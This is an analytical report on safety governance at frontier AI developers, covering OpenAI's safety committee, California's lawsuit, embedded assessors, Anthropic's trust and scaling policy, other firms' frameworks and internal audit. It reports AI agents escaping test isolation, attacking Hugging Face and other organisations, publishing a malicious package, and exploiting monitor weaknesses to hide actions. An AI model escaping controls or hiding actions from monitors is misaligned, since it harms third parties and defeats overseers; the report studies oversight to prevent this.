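OpenAI also promised to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. It had not published one by early September, but the restructuring was then less than a year old. Not For Private Gain wanted the first report to cover the SSC's part in the decisions that led to the attack, how the committee learned of earlier incidents, and how much money and staff it had. The campaign also asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and whether the committee's approval right would survive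 a sale of shares to the public, which OpenAI was reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. The report could satisfy the agreement without answering any of these questions, because the agreement requires only evidence of progress towards the mission.

OpenAI's third commitment, made in the Preparedness Framework, is to review the framework at least once a year and update it if necessary. In early September the current version was 17 months old and still described the company as it was before the restructuring.

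While it prepared a new version, OpenAI published early guidelines at the end of September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a complete argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Nuclear and aviation companies already write them. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework that would turn its guidelines into rules.

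A binding version of this rule would help the SSC more than most of the other changes OpenAI has proposed. The 2026 incidents happened during training and internal tests, when the committee had no clearly published right to be consulted. Requiring a safety case before a run could continue would create a document to review and a point at which to review it. OpenAI would still have to decide whether the SSC, the SAG or management approves the safety case.

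### California's lawsuit

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI's company and the nonprofit that controls it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. No court has yet tested its allegations.

California alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped, breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. The state also describes other attacks, including some on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it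 had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack differently in its policy paper on cybersecurity. It wrote that the models had got around controls intended to isolate them, and that the incident showed a need for stronger standards across the industry. The paper makes proposals to governments and does not answer the state's legal claims. The two accounts agree that OpenAI deliberately tested models with fewer safeguards, but differ on whether it should have known that its controls would fail. The June finding and the July crash support California's argument, although they do not show that anyone foresaw an attack on another company.

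The complaint's opening allegations refer to the nonprofit and the company together as "OpenAI" and make no separate accusation against the SSC, but they do raise a question about what the committee knows. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to provide details of all the incidents. The SSC does not need a subpoena, because the company must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its staff and models. An obvious request would be a full list of the 80 or more incidents, but it is not publicly known whether the committee has seen one.

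### Four outside assessors

In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators with continuing access to a developer's internal models, systems and staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord.

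| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its own tests and monitors may have missed | Covers one run; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is not yet agreed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview and can withhold some information |
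| Transluce | How good OpenAI's alignment tests are and what they miss | Six weeks, and no publication of results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at the company testing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that hard tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. These claims suit an outside assessor because one clear counterexample would disprove any of them.

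The assessors have much less access than employees do. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who pointed out that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, so an engineer in that position could not raise concerns about a test privately. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded assessments yet exist, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

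According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI covers the computing costs and does not pay Transluce. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact confidential information, and Transluce can tell readers if these restrictions affected its conclusions.

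Apollo has similar rights over redactions, and OpenAI cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

These terms are better than those of an earlier pilot. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to test the system that monitors its agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any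 redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

Some of the strongest criticism of the new terms came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. By his account, OpenAI said it dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately while working with outside safety researchers. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access during his last week. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

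Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the three researchers shared. A company has to protect its secrets, especially from evaluators who may later work for a rival. But the remaining staff now know that three colleagues lost their jobs over dealings with outside safety researchers, so some will say less to the new assessors. OpenAI has no published rule protecting its safety researchers the way the OCC's standards protect a bank's chief risk officer, and no public account shows that the SSC reviewed the dismissals.

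The assessments give the SSC a new source of information. Transluce can raise disputes about access or redactions with OpenAI's executives and then the committee, or go directly to the committee if that fails. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings, including those on internal models that the public will not see. Toner had to ask for the paperwork on GPT-4, whereas the directors will receive this outside report, unedited by management.

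That report will be about the quality of OpenAI's tests. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures. An assessor with that job could ask why the tests resumed on 7 July and whether anyone considered telling the committee first.

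## Anthropic's trust and its Responsible Scaling Officer

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have no financial stake in the company and elect directors to its board. Paul Christiano was one of the first trustees, before he joined OpenAI's safety committee. That committee can halt a model release, but at Anthropic only management or the board can. The trust can change who sits on the board, advise the directors and ask for outside reviews. Within management, a Responsible Scaling Officer has shared the most difficult safety decisions with the chief executive.

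### A shareholder with no money at stake

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) argued that this legal form was not enough, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. The company therefore created a new kind of stockholder, a trust that holds all of its Class T stock. This stock, now a single share, pays no money and exists mainly to elect and remove certain directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who helped design the trust, describes the stock as the trust's foundation.

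The trust's share of the board grew over time and as Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years and announced in April 2026 that the trust had reached one. The company must also notify the trust before taking certain actions that could significantly alter the company.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, in consultation with the company. Only one of the original five remains. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees and an empty seat in October 2026:

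- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who belongs to a group of scientists that advises the US government

Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, was still a trustee when Bernanke joined in mid-2026, but Cuéllar is not on the October list.

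Anthropic wants the trust to include expertise in AI safety. Unlike Christiano, none of the four current trustees made a career in that field. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees may be well qualified to choose directors, but they would need help judging whether a test of a model was any good.

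The board had seven members in April 2026:

| Director | Background | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive | Other stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei | Co-founder and president | Other stockholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investor | Other stockholders |
| Jay Kreps | Chief executive of Confluent, a data software company | The trust |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The trust |
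| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis, a drug company | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official | Probably the trust |

R&D World's *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026) notes that Anthropic had publicly credited the trust with only three of these appointments, one short of a majority. Liddell is the most likely fourth, since the other directors are two founders and an investor. Kingston, a business ethicist, examined whether the trust really elects a majority and answered "Kinda".

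### The seventh director

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, so it had to explain the trust to investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus, states that the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust controls four of the seven seats and the founders effectively control the other three.

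The trust has less control over its fourth board seat than over the other three. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary of an Associated Press article, reports that the trust elects three directors outright. It also nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The founders are expected to control the committee, according to the article. Daniela Amodei sits on it, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

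Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls most of the board. The exemption has allowed a founder to join that committee, which can block the trust's choice of the deciding director.

### What the trust could do about a dangerous model

If Anthropic planned to release a model in ten days and the trustees thought its safety tests were weak, they could tell the directors and ask for an outside review, but they couldn't order a delay. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees also can't directly dismiss the chief executive.

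A majority of the directors could do both. If the trust's three directors voted for a delay and three others voted for release, the seventh would decide. If the seventh favoured release, the trustees could replace that director only if the nominating committee agreed, and the replacement would have only a few days to study the tests.

The trust's influence comes mostly from choosing good directors well before a crisis. Directors may also take safety more seriously if they know the trustees can decline to re-elect them. Anthropic designed the trust to work this way, expecting the board to make the important decisions and the trustees to concentrate on extreme, long-term risks, such as whether executives had good reason to test future models carefully.

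In October 2026, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell, neither of whom is an AI researcher. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has long experience of an industry that must prove a product safe before selling it. However, drug companies have established methods for clinical trials, and there is no equivalent for AI models.

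### Who could end the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes, so the 2023 design let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's announcement did not give the required percentages. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

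NPR reports that the trust can be dissolved only if all seven co-founders agree and a majority of voting shareholders approve, so any one co-founder can block its dissolution.

The founders also have a share of their own, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, however many shares public investors buy. These matters include the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders. The share disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of the founders for 90 days.

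This arrangement protects Anthropic from outside investors who might want faster releases. That protection may be valuable, since banks with shareholder-friendly boards did worse in 2008. But the arrangement does not protect the trust from the founders and their employees. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that they could together neutralise the trustees' control in a dispute over whether to hold a model back for more tests.

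The employees could lose a lot of money from a delay. NPR puts their combined holdings at an estimated $232bn, or about $44m each for 5,300 people. OpenAI's staff had smaller sums at stake when they helped reverse their board's decision in 2023. Anthropic's employees also have their own class of stock, Class E, which lets them vote on certain limited matters. thezvi reports that each person's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. The employees with the most votes would then be those who had pledged the most, though their charities would still benefit from a higher share price.

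The listing made it easier for shareholders to sue over how directors balance profit and purpose. They now need only $2m of shares instead of 2% of the company, a stake worth more than $20bn at the value Anthropic reached on listing. Such a case would still be difficult to win. Experts say the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

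### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, but the executive responsible for its safety policy may own billions of dollars' worth. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. According to NPR's figures, each co-founder's stake was worth more than $20bn after the listing.

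The role comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's frontier safety framework. Under version 2.2, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, the officer approved decisions to train or deploy models based on evidence about their capabilities and safeguards. The officer also had to notify the board of any breach that created a material risk of catastrophe.

If a model might have crossed a dangerous threshold, staff wrote a report on its capabilities, and the chief executive and the officer made the final determination together. If they decided to deploy the model, they first had to send their decision and the report to the board and the trust. OpenAI's directors might have had to ask for the same material.

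The policy did not explain what would happen if the chief executive and the officer disagreed. It also did not require the board to approve the officer's appointment or removal, which the OCC's standards require for a bank's chief risk officer. A co-founder would be much harder for a chief executive to remove than Paul Moore was for HBOS. But a co-founder gains far more from a successful release than a salaried risk officer does.

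Version 2.2 also made the officer and the chief executive responsible for proposing changes to the policy, which the board had to approve after consulting the trust. The people who applied the limits could therefore suggest new ones when a limit became inconvenient, as Lehman's executives had.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several small departures from its own rules. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The company judged the risk minimal. It responded to the late tests partly by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, because it thought rushing lowered the quality of the tests.

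A change in May 2025 is harder to defend because Anthropic lowered a security requirement just before it had to meet it. Its stricter security standard, known as ASL-3, already did not require protection against model theft by highly sophisticated insiders working under a foreign state's influence. The amendment extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Eight days after it took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic did disclose the change, which let outsiders criticise it.

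Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously. Under version 2.2, these reports went to the officer, or to one or more directors if the complaint was about the officer. Anthropic promised to protect staff from retaliation for reporting. In February 2026 it added more reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation before reporting it. It published the new rules in March.

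### Dropping the pledge to pause

The first version of the policy, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels and set safeguards for each. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. A passage quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a temporary pause in training as an implicit requirement of the system.

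Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Any company has that freedom, whereas the original policy had required Anthropic to pause.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. If the most careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic also thought some of the strongest safeguards would be very hard for one company to achieve alone.

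Its thresholds had also become difficult to apply, and a promise to pause at a threshold is much less useful if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out confidently was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

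Critics who accept much of this can still object that the new policy stops requiring a pause when competitors are close, which is when a developer has the strongest commercial reason to continue. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is. Chris Painter, policy director at METR, told *Time* magazine that the change was understandable, but he worried that without the old thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and never reach a point at which the company had to stop.

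The prospectus gives critics another reason for concern. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to speed up AI research, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Its safety policy includes a threshold for the same ability, which a model would reach by doubling the pace of AI progress. Pausing at that threshold would interrupt the plan Anthropic has presented to investors.

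Under the policy then in force, the board had to approve the rewrite and consult the trust. The trust could not veto it, and the directors it had chosen did not gain a majority until Narasimhan joined on 14 April. Anthropic has not published the trustees' advice. They may have objected and failed to save the pledge, or they may have accepted the company's argument that a unilateral pause could do more harm than good.

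### Risk Reports and outside review

Version 3.0 introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets detailed goals for Anthropic's safety work, and a Risk Report, which estimates the risk from all the company's deployed models. Earlier in February the company had published a narrower report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work.

A Risk Report can tell directors more than whether a model is above or below a threshold. It can describe how several weaknesses might combine, or how confident staff are in their tests. But directors who read that the risk is "low" still have to decide what level of risk would justify a delay, and they no longer have a rule that determines this.

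Anthropic gave the trust new powers in version 3.2, effective 29 April. The trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the company's choice of reviewers needs the trust's approval. Anthropic must also brief the trustees regularly. These powers make the trust less dependent on management, because trustees who can't assess a test themselves can ask for someone qualified to look at it and can turn down a reviewer who seems too close to the company.

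Even so, management decides what to do about a bad review unless the directors intervene. The trust's new power over reviewers is also less secure than its right to elect directors, which is in the company's certificate of incorporation, because the new power comes from a policy that Anthropic revised three times in the three months after version 3.0.

### Breaches during tests and the promise of embedded evaluators

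On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured security tests, some as early as April. The Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

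By the end of August, Anthropic had halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It took these steps after dropping the pledge to pause, which supports its claim that it would still stop work voluntarily. These steps affected particular tests and training environments, so they were a much smaller sacrifice than stopping the development of a new model.

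Public accounts do not make clear when the board's safety committee or the trust learned of the breaches, or what either did about them. The trustees' right to regular briefings took effect in the same month as the earliest breaches, but management can only brief them on what it has noticed. A reviewer who checks a Risk Report's conclusions about a model may also never examine how staff configured the network for a test.

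An outsider working inside the company would have a better chance of finding such a mistake. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for embedded third-party evaluators, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators whether or not its competitors did. thezvi reads the prospectus as confirming that the company will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

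The evaluators' usefulness to the trust will depend on whom they report to. If they report only to management, the trustees will hear about a problem when an executive chooses to brief them on it. Anthropic could instead let the trust approve the evaluators, as it already does for reviewers of Risk Reports, and have the evaluators send their findings directly to the trustees and the board's safety committee. The trustees would still have to persuade the directors to act, but they could use evidence that management had not selected.

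## How other developers divide the decision, and the proposal for internal audit

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust give people outside management a formal role in safety decisions. The published policies of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI give directors little or no role in those decisions. Researchers have proposed that developers set up internal audit teams, which could tell any of these boards whether the company's safety controls work.

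### Google DeepMind

A group called the Launch Review forum "approves model releases" at Google DeepMind, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). On paper, this makes the forum stronger than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, since OpenAI's management can act without that group. But Google's description of the forum leaves out who its members are, who appoints them and whether a senior executive can overrule them.

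An older internal group at Google DeepMind, the Responsibility and Safety Council, evaluates the company's research, projects and collaborations. The company's web page *Responsibility & Safety* lists the council's chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice-president. Both work for the management whose projects they review.

Some directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, sit on an AGI Futures Council with Google's senior managers. The council makes recommendations to the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. These directors may learn more about AI than they would at an ordinary board meeting, but the council has no stated power over a release. The ethics board that DeepMind negotiated in 2014 would reportedly have had legal control of any AGI.

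Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the test a model must pass. If a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, at which it could cause severe harm without safeguards, the company assesses how much risk remains after adding them. If competitors' public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, the company may conclude that another model would add little risk.

The framework requires less before release. A model that could help someone misuse biology needs protection against theft during development, but it needs safeguards against misuse only when outsiders get access. A model that is dangerously good at AI research also needs safeguards before high-risk internal use. An "appropriate governance function," which the framework does not identify, can let the company skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

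Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in April 2026, added a section on governance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, described the update as an improvement overall but called the governance section "thin" and found that the framework still relied on internal judgment.

### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

At Microsoft, the executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, approve or reject a deployment. Stelling and colleagues, who scored twelve developers' frameworks, gave Microsoft the highest mark for making named executives responsible for risks. The company also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, Natasha Crampton, who signed the foreword to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Stelling and colleagues found that Microsoft's framework did not clearly define her duties.

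The framework they scored was subject to Microsoft's wider corporate governance, including independent internal audit, but it did not specify whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedure. Microsoft's later *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) includes thresholds for loss of control and harmful manipulation that were not in the 2025 version.

Meta's 2025 framework left the decision to a "leadership team", with input from leaders in several disciplines. The company would consult outside experts "where relevant". Meta committed to stopping development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the disasters the framework described. If a rival's model could already enable the same disaster, the commitment might not apply.

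xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was vaguer about how it would decide. Its August 2025 framework said that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risk was "material and unjustifiable". An earlier version, from February, had committed xAI to outside tests of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some circumstances. The August version dropped the first commitment and changed the second to "may notify". It did protect employees who reported breaches, including to government agencies if they saw an imminent threat to the public.

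The boards of these companies can intervene under ordinary company law even where the companies' frameworks don't provide for it. But if no policy requires management to bring them a decision, directors have to find out about it before they can intervene.

### Twelve frameworks scored

In a study published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues divided 65 criteria into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. A framework with some evidence of planning but few details earned 25%, and statements worded "we will" earned more than those worded "we may". One researcher scored governance, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

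The median score for governance was 20%, and no company reached 50%. A company that copied the best commitment its peers had made on each criterion would have scored 75%. The gap was larger than for any other group of criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because developers can adopt risk committees and auditors from banking and aviation, while methods of measuring AI risk may still have to be invented.

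These are some of the governance scores for six of the companies:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for a go or no-go decision | 75% | 75% | 50% or more | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| People who challenge management | 50% | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 25% | 10% or less |
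| Board risk committee | 90% | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 10% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Outside audit | 50% | 75% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All governance criteria | 35% | 49% | 12% | 25% | 15% | 16% |

The median score for an executive risk officer was 0%, because eight of the twelve frameworks did not mention one. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, although its policy did not make clear whether the officer made decisions or challenged them. Naver and OpenAI each scored 90% for a board risk committee. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on internal audit.

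G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had the second-highest governance score, 38%. It had a management committee for frontier AI and promised annual outside audits. SaferAI, which produced the study, disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework. It also published its reasons for every score, so readers can check whether it was generous to G42.

The study grades companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct. Meta and Amazon both scored 0% on internal audit because their frameworks assigned no role to internal auditors, although large listed companies normally have them. xAI earned marks for promising to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without the document that would have contained them.

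A high score also doesn't show that a committee works well. OpenAI scored 90% because its framework let the Safety and Security Committee review decisions and demand reports, and let the full board reverse a decision. The study did not assess whether the committee had staff, or whether anyone would tell it about a problem in time. The events of 2026 suggest that staffing and timely warning can matter more than the committee's formal powers.

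Several of the scores are for policies that companies have since replaced. The study used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still included the pledge to pause, and a version of DeepMind's framework that predates its governance section. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* lists four versions in under two years, so any such table soon becomes outdated.

### The argument for internal audit

Schuett argues for internal audit in the formal sense, meaning a team that reports to the board, rather than just any check a company carries out on itself. In 2024, he found no public sign that any frontier developer had such a team.

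Much of his argument is about evaluations. A developer may never test for a particular ability, so auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and compare them with those of other companies. Laboratory results may not reliably predict what a model does in ordinary use. Auditors could try to predict later results from earlier ones, which would give directors some idea of how much to trust the evaluations. They could also sit in when staff discuss a worrying result, since those staff may want to release the model. A model might also behave well only because it has detected a test, and auditors with enough technical skill could look for this directly.

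Auditors could also hire outside hackers to test the company's security. Auditors could attend meetings, interview people and read documents to find out whether staff follow the company's safety framework or comply with it only superficially.

Third, Schuett proposes that internal auditors serve as a contact for whistleblowers. If an engineer sees signs that a model is seeking power and the research lead threatens to fire them for objecting, the engineer could go to the auditors, who would take the case to the board. The information would stay inside the company. At Anthropic under version 2.2, by contrast, such a report went first to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approved releases.

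The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that link it with stronger controls and less fraud. But well-run companies may also be more likely to have good auditors, just as cautious banks were more likely to have strong risk officers. Schuett thinks it is hard to tell whether auditors would have changed anything in OpenAI's 2023 crisis.

### How to set up an audit team

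*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) breaks the proposal into choices about scope, staff, timing and access. In its design, a chief audit executive would propose a yearly plan that covers the largest risks first, and the board or one of its committees would approve it. In one hypothetical plan, auditors spend 100 days checking tests of a model's hacking ability and 80 days checking how the company responds to incidents.

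How well this reporting line works depends on which directors receive the findings. Internal auditors usually report to a board's audit committee, which mainly oversees a company's finances, as Boeing's did. A developer would do better to send findings on AI to directors responsible for AI, but most of the twelve frameworks did not name any.

Audits can cover the model, the systems around it or the way the company makes decisions. An audit of the model might check whether its safeguards resist attack. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive and goes out of date as attackers find new methods. An audit of the surrounding systems checks things such as access to the weights, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary IT auditors already know how to do much of this.

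Audits of decision-making are the cheapest because they rely mostly on interviews and documents, but they can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and written incident policies. It still left a known software flaw unrepaired, and hackers exploited the flaw in 2017.

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Employees know the company and can review confidential information without it leaving the company. Outsiders look more independent and can start sooner, but a firm that also sells the company advice has a reason to please it. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in specialists when needed. A company can also change the mix over time, as the British bank Monzo did when it hired outsiders for all its internal audits in 2018 and then moved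 most of the work in-house by 2024.

Auditors normally have unrestricted access to whatever they need. At an AI developer, that could mean copying the weights of a dangerous model to an auditor's computer, which would create a new way to steal them. The company could instead let auditors examine sensitive material in a secure room, for a limited time, while it records what they do. If it still refuses access, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to give only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affected their conclusions.

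High-risk areas in most industries get an audit once a year. AI development moves too fast for annual audits to be enough everywhere, so a developer could add six- to eight-week reviews after an incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities.

### One audit, step by step

OpenAI's monitors did not run during the evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The following hypothetical audit shows how a team might find such a gap earlier.

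A developer requires an automated monitor to read the reasoning of every agent in a security evaluation and alert an engineer to any sign of escape. After a minor incident, a board committee asks the head of internal audit whether the monitor ran in all of last quarter's evaluations.

The auditors first read the rule and consider whether it would work if everyone followed it. They find that any team leader can switch the monitor off without telling anyone. Auditors call this a weakness in the control's design.

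The auditors then check what staff did. The evaluation team's list might leave out tests that nobody monitored, so the auditors make a separate list from the records of the computers that ran the tests. They find 40 evaluations and compare each with the monitor's logs. The monitor ran throughout 34 of them, stopped partway through four and never started in two. A report that gave only the 85% coverage figure would omit that staff had removed most of the model's safeguards in the two unmonitored tests.

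In interviews, engineers explain that the monitor slowed down long tests, so a team leader agreed to do without it. The auditors also choose ten old alerts and check whether anyone responded to each. No one had responded to three of them, and the system had deleted the data needed to investigate two others.

The auditors rate the problem as serious and recommend that the software block any test from starting without the monitor unless a named senior manager signs an exception. They also recommend that the company keep its logs longer. Management names someone to make the changes and sets a deadline. The committee gets the full report, and the auditors repeat the comparison after the deadline.

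The auditors needed written procedures, interviews and computer logs, but not the model's weights. They compared a rule with a record and did not have to judge how dangerous the model was. They still cannot tell the committee whether the monitor would notice an agent that disguised its reasoning, because that would take a technical test of the monitor.

Even a quick review would have been too slow in July 2026, when OpenAI restarted its tests three days after agents crashed a server. Software that automatically compared running tests with the monitor's logs could have raised an alarm within minutes. Gomez and colleagues call this continuous auditing and consider it the least mature of their options. If the auditors' software also stopped tests, the auditors would be running a safety control that someone else would have to audit.

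### Objections

Internal audit requires busy researchers to answer questions and find documents, and a serious finding can delay a launch. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors might have added weeks or months by finding flaws in that work. He argues that a delay can be in a company's own interest. Alphabet lost $100bn in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But that loss followed wrong answers, so it is weak evidence that investors would reward a company for delaying a launch to prevent a remote catastrophe. A company can reduce the burden of audit by auditing the riskiest work most often and collecting logs automatically.

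Senior managers can also capture an audit team through informal influence, even if it reports to the board. They may control its budget, invite its members to apply for better jobs or make clear which questions are unwelcome. The inquiry into HBOS found fault with that bank's internal auditors as well as its risk staff. The board could reduce this influence by controlling the head of audit's appointment, pay and dismissal, as a bank's board does for its chief risk officer under the OCC's standards. A developer should also avoid asking researchers to audit controls they recently built. Neither protection helps much if the directors side with management.

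Few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing, and Gomez and colleagues would bring in outside experts. The shortage is most serious for audits of models. A competent auditor with no background in machine learning could have carried out most of the hypothetical audit above, so a developer can start before it finds people trained in both fields.

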